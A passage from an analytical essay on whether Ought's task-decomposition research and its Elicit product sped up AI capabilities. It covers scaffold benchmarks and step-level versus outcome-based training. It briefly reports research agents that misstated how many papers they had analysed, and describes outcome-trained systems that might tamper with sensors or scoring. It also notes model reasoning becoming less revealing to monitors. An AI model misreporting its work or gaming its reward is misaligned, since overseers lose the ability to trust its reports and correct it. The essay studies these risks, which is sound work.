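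Splitting the task up this far would be useless without error correction, because a model that gets 99% of its moves right makes a mistake every 100 moves on average. The system, called MAKER, therefore asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discards replies with warning signs such as bad formatting. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct move wins with probability

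1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the whole run would succeed only about a third of the time. A lead of four raises that to about 99%. These figures assume independent votes, which is why it matters to discard replies that might share a mistake. The researchers also defined in advance what counted as a step, so the run shows that models can carry out a long decomposition, but not whether they can devise one.

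Meyerson and colleagues credit research on splitting tasks among small language models, on algorithms built from model calls, and on error correction in communications and quantum computing. Their background section doesn't mention factored cognition by name. They wanted reliability at low cost, and they emphasise that small models are good enough.

Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning models inspired their approach, and they compare it with coding agents and with earlier systems in which a model delegates work to copies of itself. They also had earlier work of their own to draw on. Omar Khattab had led a 2022 Stanford project on combining model calls with document search, and that project is one of the 35 works on Ought's list. The likeliest trace of safety research in their introduction is a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues, apparently OpenAI's paper on summarizing books, which they cite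 as an example of a method that works only for a specific task.

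## Did it speed up automated research tools?

Ought's work probably brought AI tools for reviewing scientific papers forward by a few months. It probably did almost nothing to speed up the automated research now under way inside AI companies. Those companies seem to have made that research possible mainly through outcome-based training, the approach Ought hoped to replace. Evidence about Elicit, Ought's research assistant, is plentiful, but most of it comes from the company itself.

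### From nonprofit project to company

Ought built Elicit largely on other companies' language models. OpenAI listed Elicit in December 2021 as one of the first partner applications for GPT-3, according to Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University's library.

In a forum post, Stuhlmüller gave two reasons for building it. The first was to test whether a program could answer a scientific question by breaking it into subquestions, finding papers on each, answering from the abstracts, and summarising the answers. The second was to make AI more useful for policy and other important decisions. Ought's goal, as stated in *Ought’s theory of change*, was to steer how AI improved, so that AI would help more with long-term forecasting and planning than with persuasion or military robotics. Ought did not expect to stop AI from improving.

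Stuhlmüller also wanted decomposition to match or beat end-to-end training with the models available at the time, so Elicit had to be good at research.

In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and most of the staff moved there. Ought (2023) says a board with no conflicts of interest in the new company made the decision. Its members were Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and the inventor of iterated amplification, Paul Christiano. They consulted nonprofit lawyers and got an independent valuation. Ought received an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might start up again if Elicit makes a profit for its investors.

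The board also thought it might be important to keep AI as capable of helping people find good answers as the technology allowed. So people who had donated to Ought for safety reasons had helped create a company that intended to stay at the technical frontier.

| Date | Monthly users | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | About 10,000 | Mostly grants to Ought |
| September 2023 | More than 200,000 | $9 million seed round |
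| February 2025 | More than 400,000 | $22 million, at a valuation of $100 million |

These are the organisations' own counts. Elicit's *AI for pharmaceutical research* gives a much larger figure of over 5 million researchers but doesn't state the period, so the figure presumably includes everyone who has ever tried the product.

Elicit soon had competition. By about April 2023, Tay had listed Scispace, Consensus, Zeta-alpha and Scite's assistant as similar tools. Counting from OpenAI's listing, Elicit was ahead of these four by at most sixteen months, and by less for any that came out before April. Its competitors could also use commercial language models, so a reasonable guess is that Elicit gave researchers a useful tool of this kind a few months sooner. That counts as capability spillover only if Elicit sped up AI research or if other developers could reuse its methods.

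### How Ought improved its programs

The best record of those methods is the 2023 paper on iterated decomposition. Reppert and colleagues use the term for a loop that a developer runs by hand:

1. Write a crude split of the task. To describe a placebo, for example, the program first finds the most relevant passage and then answers from it.
2. Run the program on papers for which people have already written down the correct answers.
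3. Score the results.
4. Open the failed runs in ICE, Ought's display for model calls, and find the step that went wrong.
5. Refine that step by splitting it further, supplying more context or changing the prompt. Then test again, until the program is good enough or the time and money run out.

The baseline in each case was Elicit's existing top-paragraph method.

| Task | Test set | Baseline | Final program |
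|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a trial | 20 descriptions | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to their treatment | 135 groups of participants | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

On the second task, the baseline wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, and each time the ranking step had picked a paragraph without the answer. The team replaced that step by showing the model each paragraph and measuring how likely it was to reply that the excerpt did not mention the answer. The program kept the paragraphs for which that reply was unlikely, and accuracy rose to 61%.

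The records then showed that the answering step often left out details. For example, a paper might call adherence generally good and then give figures, but the model would repeat only the general remark. The team added worked examples with answers written by an expert to the prompt, and accuracy reached 70%.

Adding steps did not always improve accuracy. The new paragraph selection had raised accuracy to 61%, but it fell to 54% when the team added a step that removed unnecessary paragraphs. It also fell to 54% when they instead had a model add missing context to each paragraph. The extra context had helped the program identify the experiments and groups in a trial, but for adherence it mostly added noise.

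The baseline on this task was also weaker than it looks. The papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would apparently have scored about 59%, compared with the baseline's 53%. The final program's 70% is about 11 points better than that, rather than the 17 points it gained over the baseline. Reppert and colleagues also warn that their significance test treats the answers as independent, although several often come from the same trial.

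The third result is the best evidence that the method works more widely. The team developed the program on medical trials, then used it on questions about language-processing papers, changing only the examples. The variants they tried ranked in the same order of accuracy as before. They counted an answer as correct if it meant the same as the expert's. On a stricter measure based on overlapping words, the score rose from 15% to 32%.

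It is unclear how much of this came from decomposition. On the second and third tasks, the gains came from choosing better paragraphs and adding worked examples, and developers had been putting examples in prompts since GPT-3. People designed the decompositions, and the model made only occasional choices. They also always had the correct answers to test against, which a developer with a new kind of question would have to collect first. The paper therefore gave other developers a sensible and useful way to debug a program, but this was far from a large jump in what models could do.

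### What Elicit does now

Reppert and colleagues listed what was still needed for models to run the whole loop themselves, including faster testing, cheaper runs and debugging tools that models could use.

Elicit has since moved partway toward agent loops. In 2025 it began rebuilding its product around agents, and it launched the first ones in beta that December. Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun explained the design in a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. The agent writes a short program in a special-purpose language, for instance to screen papers and then extract data from each one. Ordinary software runs the program, so every paper gets the same treatment, even in a set of thousands. The model chooses the steps, as in an agent loop, but it cannot skip any of them unnoticed once the program is running.

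Stuhlmüller illustrated the problem with an informal test. He asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had really analysed. He said they typically replied that they had not done all 100. He blamed outcome-based training, because someone who looked only at the finished report would not have noticed the gap. He also thought Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties to Elicit's, but he said he had not followed it closely, and he did not claim that Anthropic had taken the idea from Elicit.

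In July 2026, Elicit opened its search, report and systematic-review functions to outside software, so an agent running on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can now call them (Elicit, 2026). This makes Elicit a component of general research agents, which is closer to capability spillover than a website for reading papers is. But its sources are mostly academic papers and clinical trials, and improving an AI model probably requires code and computing power more than a better literature search.

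Elicit's main evidence that its agent reasons well is similarly narrow. It comes from *BioDecisionBench*, a test that Elicit wrote itself, with 40 tasks based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit reports that its agent raised 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. Elicit also describes its models as trained on the test, and if it means that literally, the comparison is very weak evidence.

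### The founders' reply on capabilities

A research tool that helps doctors read papers can also help people build more powerful AI. While Elicit was still part of Ought, Stuhlmüller accepted that it made a "non-zero contribution" to AI capabilities, but he gave three reasons to expect it to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall.

He first argued that Elicit could speed up machine learning a lot only if it was extremely useful, in which case it would also be extremely useful for safety research.

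He also promised to benefit safety more by concentrating on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted that Ought was "not doing this very well today". He said Ought would favour altruistic people when choosing collaborators and users, and would monitor use to prevent abuse. As a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a product that sold.

Finally, he argued that many organisations and tools were explicitly meant to advance machine learning, so it would be surprising if Elicit, a product aimed at safety research, contributed much by comparison.

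Even if Elicit saved every researcher the same number of hours, most of the total would go to capabilities research, because far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. Elicit also searched academic papers, while a lot of conceptual safety writing appeared on blogs and forums, so it may have been less useful to the researchers Ought most wanted to help.

Elicit did not build its business around safety researchers, despite the promise to put them first. In October 2023, soon after the separation, it still listed support for technical alignment research among its aims, alongside policy, coordination and wiser behaviour in general. By 2026 its largest group of users was academics and other individuals, and its most prominent paying customers were drug companies. In April of that year it had agreements with about 30% of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies, according to Elicit's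 *What's going on in AI?* (2026). By June it was working with seven of the top 20 life-science companies.

Elicit says it can't start with problems that lack good revenue potential, so it looks for profitable work that resembles the problems it ultimately cares about. The best fit so far is health economics, where companies estimate whether a drug is worth its price. There is no simple way to check these estimates, and the reasoning combines science, economics and regulation. Elicit concedes that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI, apart from helping with biological risks. It hopes to reach policy and government later.

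Elicit has also loosened its control over access. Anyone with a suitable paid subscription can now connect Elicit to their own software. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to favour altruistic users, although Elicit may still monitor for abuse.

Stuhlmüller's prediction about capabilities has held up better than his promise about safety. Helping a drug company defend its prices does very little to speed up AI. Some AI developers have used the product. Elicit named OpenAI among its users' employers in 2023, and its announcement suggested asking for all the datasets used to study logical reasoning, which a machine-learning researcher might plausibly want. But only a handful of OpenAI's staff may have used it, and Elicit's published totals do not separate machine-learning researchers from other users. If a large share of users turned out to work on AI models, the original objection would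 deserve more weight.

### Automated research inside AI companies

AI companies have automated some of their own research much more extensively. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% is a rough internal measure, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The share of code is an even rougher measure of progress, because a company can write much more code without learning much more.

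OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

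An outside test found a similar limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Very little of this appears to come from Elicit, because the companies' agents do best at the kind of work Elicit avoids. Elicit points out that AI has improved fastest on tasks that are easy to verify and need no new ideas. In one popular form of automated research, a person sets a numerical target and agents keep changing a program to improve the score. The score shows whether a change worked, so nobody has to judge the reasoning behind it. Elicit tries to help where no such score exists, by breaking the work into parts that a person or model can check.

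The way the models are trained also suggests that the companies didn't build their research agents on Ought's ideas. Stuhlmüller said in the June interview that all the models are trained on outcomes, as Ought had feared they would be. If the companies had used Ought's ideas, they would more likely have trained the agents to follow steps that people had approved.

Elicit also seems to have learned more from the AI companies than they learned from it. It started rebuilding around agents in March or April 2025, when AI companies were already developing them. It added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the agents it launched the next month depended on models having improved enough to plan longer tasks. Elicit's system for automating its own engineering now delivers 30 to 50 code changes a week.

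Some researchers at the companies knew about Ought's work. Reppert and colleagues thank Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, for feedback on the 2023 paper, along with Ethan Perez, whose 2020 work on question decomposition came up earlier. They also thank Harrison Chase and Stanislas Polu, the creators of LangChain and Dust, so Ought was in direct contact with the people behind both toolkits. But Chase and Polu had already released their software by then, and giving feedback on a paper is weak evidence that someone later used its methods.

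A funder should therefore attribute almost none of the speedup in the companies' automated research to Ought. The estimate that Ought sped up literature-review tools by a few months is better supported, and most of the people who benefited probably weren't working on AI.

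## How much capability do scaffolds add, and does the gain last?

Changing the scaffold can still change a model's score by tens of percentage points. Much of that seems to depend on how well the scaffold suits the model, and it is unclear how much comes from splitting up tasks. The gain from a hand-built scaffold also tends to fade as developers train newer models to do the same work without it. Both points limit the harm that spillover could have done, since bringing a technique forward by a few weeks matters less if the technique adds little or soon becomes unnecessary. But developers can also train models on the runs a scaffold produces, and the gain may then last after the scaffold is no longer used.

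### Gains measured in training compute

Ten-point gains on a mathematics test and a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain, so that they can be compared. This is how many times as much computation a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement without the technique. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, Ought's early backer.

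The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure the same model's score with the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute it would take to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The estimate for chain of thought comes from comparing two sizes of Google's PaLM. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the 540-billion-parameter version took about nine times as much compute as the 62-billion-parameter version. On the GSM8K word problems, the smaller version did better with chain-of-thought prompting than the larger one did without it. On that test, the prompting therefore helped about as much as using nine times the training compute. The gain was smaller on most of the other mathematics tests, and in a repeat of the estimate with newer models and different tests.

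Davidson and colleagues estimated that web browsing in WebGPT improved results on a question-answering test as much as a 13-fold increase in training compute would have. OpenAI used only about 0.01% of GPT-3's original training compute to add it. They also estimated that process supervision was equivalent to about an 8-fold increase in training compute on a mathematics test, compared with using a checker trained only on final answers.

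Their example for agents was LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions and tests the code it writes. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on short programming problems, a gain they estimated was equivalent to using more than 10 times as much computation in training. LATS also used roughly 80 times as much computation per problem, so a developer would save on training but pay much more to run the model.

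These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Davidson and colleagues worked them out from other people's published results and did not have high confidence in any single one. Extra training compute usually helps with many tasks at once, whereas a calculator mostly helps with arithmetic. The measure also can't be applied to tasks that a model cannot attempt on its own, such as running laboratory equipment, and scaffolds may matter most for these tasks.

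The figures are also out of date. The ninefold gain from chain of thought was measured against a model that answered immediately. Developers now train large reasoning models to write out their reasoning, so prompting them to do so can't produce the same gain.

The size of a gain is also different from how much sooner it arrived. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, a gain equivalent to nine times the compute matches about 19 months of growth. But if safety-funded work brought chain-of-thought prompting forward by two weeks, it gave developers two extra weeks with that gain rather than 19 extra months of progress.

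### Why two recent studies disagree

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much scaffolds matter now. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on scientific work such as simulating molecules, identifying metal ions in a solution and inferring the layout of a hidden circuit. The study measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

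*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that test general-purpose assistants on web search, file use and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with one scaffold and 84% with another.

| | Science study | GAIA study |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | More than 25,000, in eight domains | 5,907, at two levels of difficulty |
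| Models | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview; GPT-5.5 |
| Scaffolds | ReAct; structured tool calling | ReAct; planner, actor and rater; planner then executor |
| Main result | The scaffold accounts for 1.5% of explained variance | Up to 28 points between scaffolds for one model |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The share of variance due to scaffolds depends on how much the models differ, as well as on how much the scaffolds do. Suppose one scaffold beats another by ten points with every model. If two models average 30% and 80%, the choice of scaffold accounts for about 4% of the variance in the four scores. If they average 70% and 80%, it accounts for half.

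The science study compared very unequal models but nearly identical scaffolds. GPT-4o dates from 2024, more than a year before Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on the ion-identification tasks the strongest and weakest models were more than five standard units apart in reasoning ability. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, while in the other it makes the calls through a structured interface. The tools and the rest of the loop were identical, and neither scaffold had a separate planner or checker. The 1.5% therefore mostly measures a difference in format and isn't evidence that a planner or checker would add little.

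Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including the tool calls and their results, and let them continue. On routine workflows, such as assembling a program to predict a material's properties, one or two correct steps raised the success rate. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when given a nearly finished run. This is better evidence that a scaffold can't make up for weak reasoning than the 1.5% figure is, because the agents got much more help than a scaffold normally provides.

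Starace's scaffolds differed much more. One used the model as a planner that split up the task, an actor that carried out the pieces and a rater that reviewed progress. Another had the model write a full plan before it got access to any tools. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold at least as much as the weakest.

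The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software error in handling results from Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The error occurred when the model fetched web pages, and it mostly affected the two scaffolds with planners. Excluding the failed runs could overstate these scaffolds' performance if the pages that triggered the error belonged to harder questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

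Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, because reasoning costs were unpredictable in pilot runs. Without that mode, a separate planning step may supply thinking that the model would normally do itself. The gap might be smaller with reasoning on, which is how many people would use these models for hard questions.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the two scaffolds with planners had a search tool and a text editor. Only those two can be compared fairly, and they had almost the same effect for Opus. We don't know how much of Opus's improvement came from planning and how much came from better tools.

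Some differences between scaffolds remained in the clean comparison. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% with a plan written in advance and 75.2% with three roles, although the confidence intervals overlap. With a plan written in advance, Haiku scored 22.6% on the easier questions, clearly below its scores with the other two scaffolds, so adding structure can hurt a weak model.

The two studies are compatible given these details. Replacing a weak model with a strong one matters far more than changing the format of tool calls, but giving the same model different tools and steps can still change its score a lot.

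### Matching the scaffold to the model

A scaffold that is excellent for one model can be terrible for another. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested this on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce results from a published paper using its code and data. They ran three models on the same 39 tasks in different scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Scaffold from the model's maker |
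|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in OpenAI's Codex CLI, yet CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6. Reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, but the two GPT-5.4 runs compared here used the same setting.

According to the run records, part of the reason is that GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from images of figures in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. When an agent gave up on the paper's own code and took an answer from a figure instead, it was right only about half the time. Nadgir and colleagues concluded that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold affects which approaches a model tries and the model determines how well they work.

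Even scaffolds with equal scores can solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each task was solved by at least one of the scaffolds tested with that model, so a developer who could pick the right scaffold for each would have scored 100%.

The same study includes a small test of decomposition. Codex CLI lets a model hand work to subagents, which resembles Ought's tree of copies. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% without subagents, and between 92.3% and 97.4% when it could run up to one, three, six or nine at once. One task is worth 2.6 points, so these results differ by at most two tasks. On 19 tasks from a different mix of fields, it scored 89.5% without subagents and 84.2% at each of the two highest limits. Delegation made no clear difference, but the scores were already close to the maximum, and GPT-5.4 may not have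 used all the subagents it was allowed.

A large recent gap between scaffolds comes from how they handle memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules an agent has to work out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's context management, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

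The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the model's score.

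Whether this counts as added capability depends on the baseline. The Provider Adapter adds 37 points over the standard harness, but it may only be removing a handicap, since the standard harness makes the model start again from its own notes. Either way, little of the gain comes from factored cognition, because the Provider Adapter preserves a reasoning state that outsiders can't read instead of passing readable text between small, isolated steps, as Ought did.

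At the other extreme, a scaffold may do so much of the task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched each page of results and submitted the final records. Two frontier models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The test also gave invented records in the right format as much credit as correct ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and checked the records for accuracy, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

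This matters for spillover because a developer's code can produce a high score on one task without adding any general capability. That is probably true of some of the accuracy gains from Ought's pipelines, such as the placebo program.

### How a gain moves into the model

Developers can often train a model to do what a scaffold used to do for it. They use a prompt or scaffold to get the model to solve problems step by step, then train it on the successful attempts with the extra instructions removed. If this works, the model takes similar steps without the prompt or scaffold.

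Models began absorbing the gains from scaffolds early on. In a 2022 paper that Davidson and colleagues describe, Huang and others trained a model on reasoning it had written itself. Its scores rose on several mathematics and reasoning tests, with or without chain-of-thought prompting. The original safety plan also included absorption, since iterated amplification trains the model to give the combined answer directly.

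*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gains from help during training last once the help is removed. The paper uses "scaffold" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean hints and strategies in the prompt rather than the software around an agent. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5, a stronger model, looked at where a small student model was failing and revised the hints. The researchers then removed all the hints and tested the student alone.

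In one group of simulated household tasks, for example, the student had to put away two objects but often placed only one. The teacher added a strategy for finding and placing the second. After training, the student was no longer given the strategy, but its success rate on these tasks was about 15 points higher than that of a model trained by the same method without hints.

Hints help because of the way this kind of training works. The student makes a group of *G* attempts at a task, and the training method rewards attempts that do better than the group average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

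1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ.

With eight attempts per group and a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups contain both successes and failures. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, that share rises to about 94%, so the student can learn almost every time from a task that was nearly useless for training.

Across all the household tasks, the student succeeded 93.9% of the time without hints, 7.2 points more than the model trained without hints. Its accuracy was 4.0 points higher on questions that required searching for information. The improvement depended on practising without help, so the researchers showed the student the general strategies in at most half of the groups of attempts. When they showed the strategies every time, the student did worse than if it had never seen any. A fixed set of strategies from an earlier project also made it worse, which suggests that hints need to change as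 the student improves.

These experiments used small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested hints rather than whole agent programs. They show that a model can internalize a gain from outside help. It is harder to tell how much of the progress in frontier agents came this way, because AI companies publish little about their training data.

Some indirect evidence suggests that companies train models to work in their own scaffolds. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared its own general scaffold with toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the general scaffold, 71.3% in Anthropic's toolkit and 47.1% in OpenAI's. Switching to Anthropic's toolkit lowered GPT-5.2's score from 57.4% to 53.5%, so the toolkit was not simply better for every model. *AgencyBench* suggests that Anthropic fitted Claude's training to its own tools.

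This comparison covers only ten scenarios, and GPT-5.2 gained just 1.3 points from OpenAI's toolkit. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.6 also did better in CORE-Agent than in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a model does not always do best in its maker's scaffold. But if Li and colleagues are right, training can either teach a model to work without a scaffold or make it better with one particular scaffold and so more dependent on it.

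### How long hand-built structure lasts

Some scaffolds become obsolete because models improve for unrelated reasons. Ought attributed most of its accuracy gains to getting around its model's limit of about 4,000 tokens. Two of the Claude models in Starace's study can take in 200,000, enough for most full scientific papers. Checking each paragraph separately may still make the work easier to inspect, but it is no longer needed to fit a paper into the model.

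Models can now write scaffolds too, which makes designing one by hand less valuable. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent attempted tasks in a very basic scaffold. A second agent read the records, worked out why each attempt had succeeded or failed, and proposed changes to the prompts, tools, memory or order of steps. After each batch of tasks, it combined the proposals into changes that should help across the whole field. One problem found in the records was that coding agents often saved their changes too early and so submitted an empty file of edits. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%.

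The resulting scaffolds did better than human-designed ones in tests in four fields. The procedure is close to Ought's iterated decomposition, except that a model does the developer's work. Hao and colleagues' method still needs tasks whose answers a program can check, which limits where it can replace a human designer.

The basic agent loop has lasted much better than any particular way of splitting up a task. Both of the 2026 studies that seemed to conflict still used the ReAct loop, which dates from 2022. Structures that took more work to design, such as Ought's pipelines for particular questions, seem to become outdated fastest.

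An obsolete scaffold could still have a lasting effect if a company trained later models on the scaffold's runs. Among the projects with a safety motive, WebGPT is the most likely case. OpenAI could have reused WebGPT's human demonstrations, or what it learned from collecting them, in later agents. There is no public sign that any company trained a model on runs from Ought's software.

Such early data also has limited value, because companies can make their own. Once a model can follow an agent loop, a developer can have it attempt thousands of tasks and keep the successful runs. Guidance is also cheap, since the teacher model in the AutoScaffold experiments cost only a few dollars per training run. A company that started collecting runs two weeks early would therefore probably have its trained model about two weeks early at most. That lead could grow only if the new model sped up the company's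 own research.

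## What did AI safety get in return?

Research on decomposition gave AI safety some useful experiments and an accurate warning. It did not produce the powerful AI systems Ought most wanted, ones that learn from feedback on their steps instead of their results. The largest benefit anyone could claim for this research is that today's models write out much of their reasoning in words people can read. By the tests of influence applied earlier to chain-of-thought prompting, decomposition research deserves little credit for that. The benefit may be shrinking, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

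### Ought's case for supervising steps

A 2022 essay by Ought started from the premise that people can trust something because they have seen it work many times or because they understand how it works. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Outcome-based training relies on trust from past results, while process supervision relies on trust from understanding how something works.

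Ought's short-term argument was that many important tasks have no results to learn from. A developer can easily train a model to keep people watching videos because the feedback arrives within minutes, but nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast about a vaccine's effects. If developers trained only on results, AI would get good at persuasion and engagement long before it got good at policy or long-range planning. Supervising the steps a model takes would help with policy and planning.

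The long-term argument was that a system learning to get high scores may eventually cheat, by tampering with a sensor or corrupting the institution that does the scoring, because that is easier than doing the job. Ought hoped to remove this incentive by building systems from parts whose roles people understood and judging each part on how well it did its own job.

Ought also thought that early work could decide which style of system won. Developers can nearly always improve a system on any one measure by adjusting all its parts together, but the parts then drift from their original roles until nobody can interpret them separately, and this is hard to reverse. Ought hoped that step-based systems could also persist if one component reviewed every proposed change and rejected those that raised the score by blurring the parts' roles. It admitted that step-based systems were the less stable of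 the two styles, but considered the outcome still open.

A commenter on Ought's essay asked why the people running a system would add such a rule, since they would "face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to succeed because they cost less. For example, the maker of a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and share the cost of training them with their other users. Someone replied that a system trained only on results may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, which would worry its operators even if they never thought about catastrophic risk.

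That reply helps Ought only if such failures hurt a company more than better scores help it. Ought's own staff were not confident of this. In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues forecast that outcome-based training would win on performance without better infrastructure. They said it had not won yet because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in a single call.

### Step-level feedback in mathematics

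The early experiments were fairly encouraging. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of word problems also used in chain-of-thought research. The paper cited Ought's essay, and Ought had credited Uesato with some of the ideas in it.

Researchers measured how often a model got the wrong answer and how often it reached the right answer through a wrong step. The second measure catches errors that checking only the final answer would miss, such as two mistakes that cancel out.

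In the outcome-based version, a model with 70 billion parameters received five worked examples, attempted the training problems, and learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Some versions added a checker, a second model that scored 96 attempts at each problem to help choose one. The researchers trained the checker either on whether final answers were right or on people's judgments of individual steps.

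| What the model learned from | Checker | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
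| Its own solutions that the checker scored highest | Trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Learning from human-written steps made little difference to the answers but seems to have made the reasoning much sounder. The figures for flawed steps are rough, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

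The last row is awkward for Ought because that model learned without any human judgments of steps, yet few of its steps were flawed. The reason seems to be that the checker's scores agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and warned that it might be specific to their data. If it held more widely, developers could get most of the benefit without paying anyone to read the steps. Labelling steps was slow, and the team ended up with usable labels for only 1,560 solutions.

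*Let's verify step by step*, published in 2023 by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, tested step-level feedback on harder mathematics. It found that checkers trained on steps picked out correct solutions more reliably than checkers trained on final answers. Davidson and colleagues based their eightfold estimate for process supervision on a comparison of this kind. Process supervision therefore briefly looked like a way to make models both safer and more capable. If developers had kept using it, it would have been a real case of capability spillover.

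### Why reasoning models learned from answers

Developers mostly took the opposite approach, as Stuhlmüller acknowledged in 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its choice in unusual detail when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

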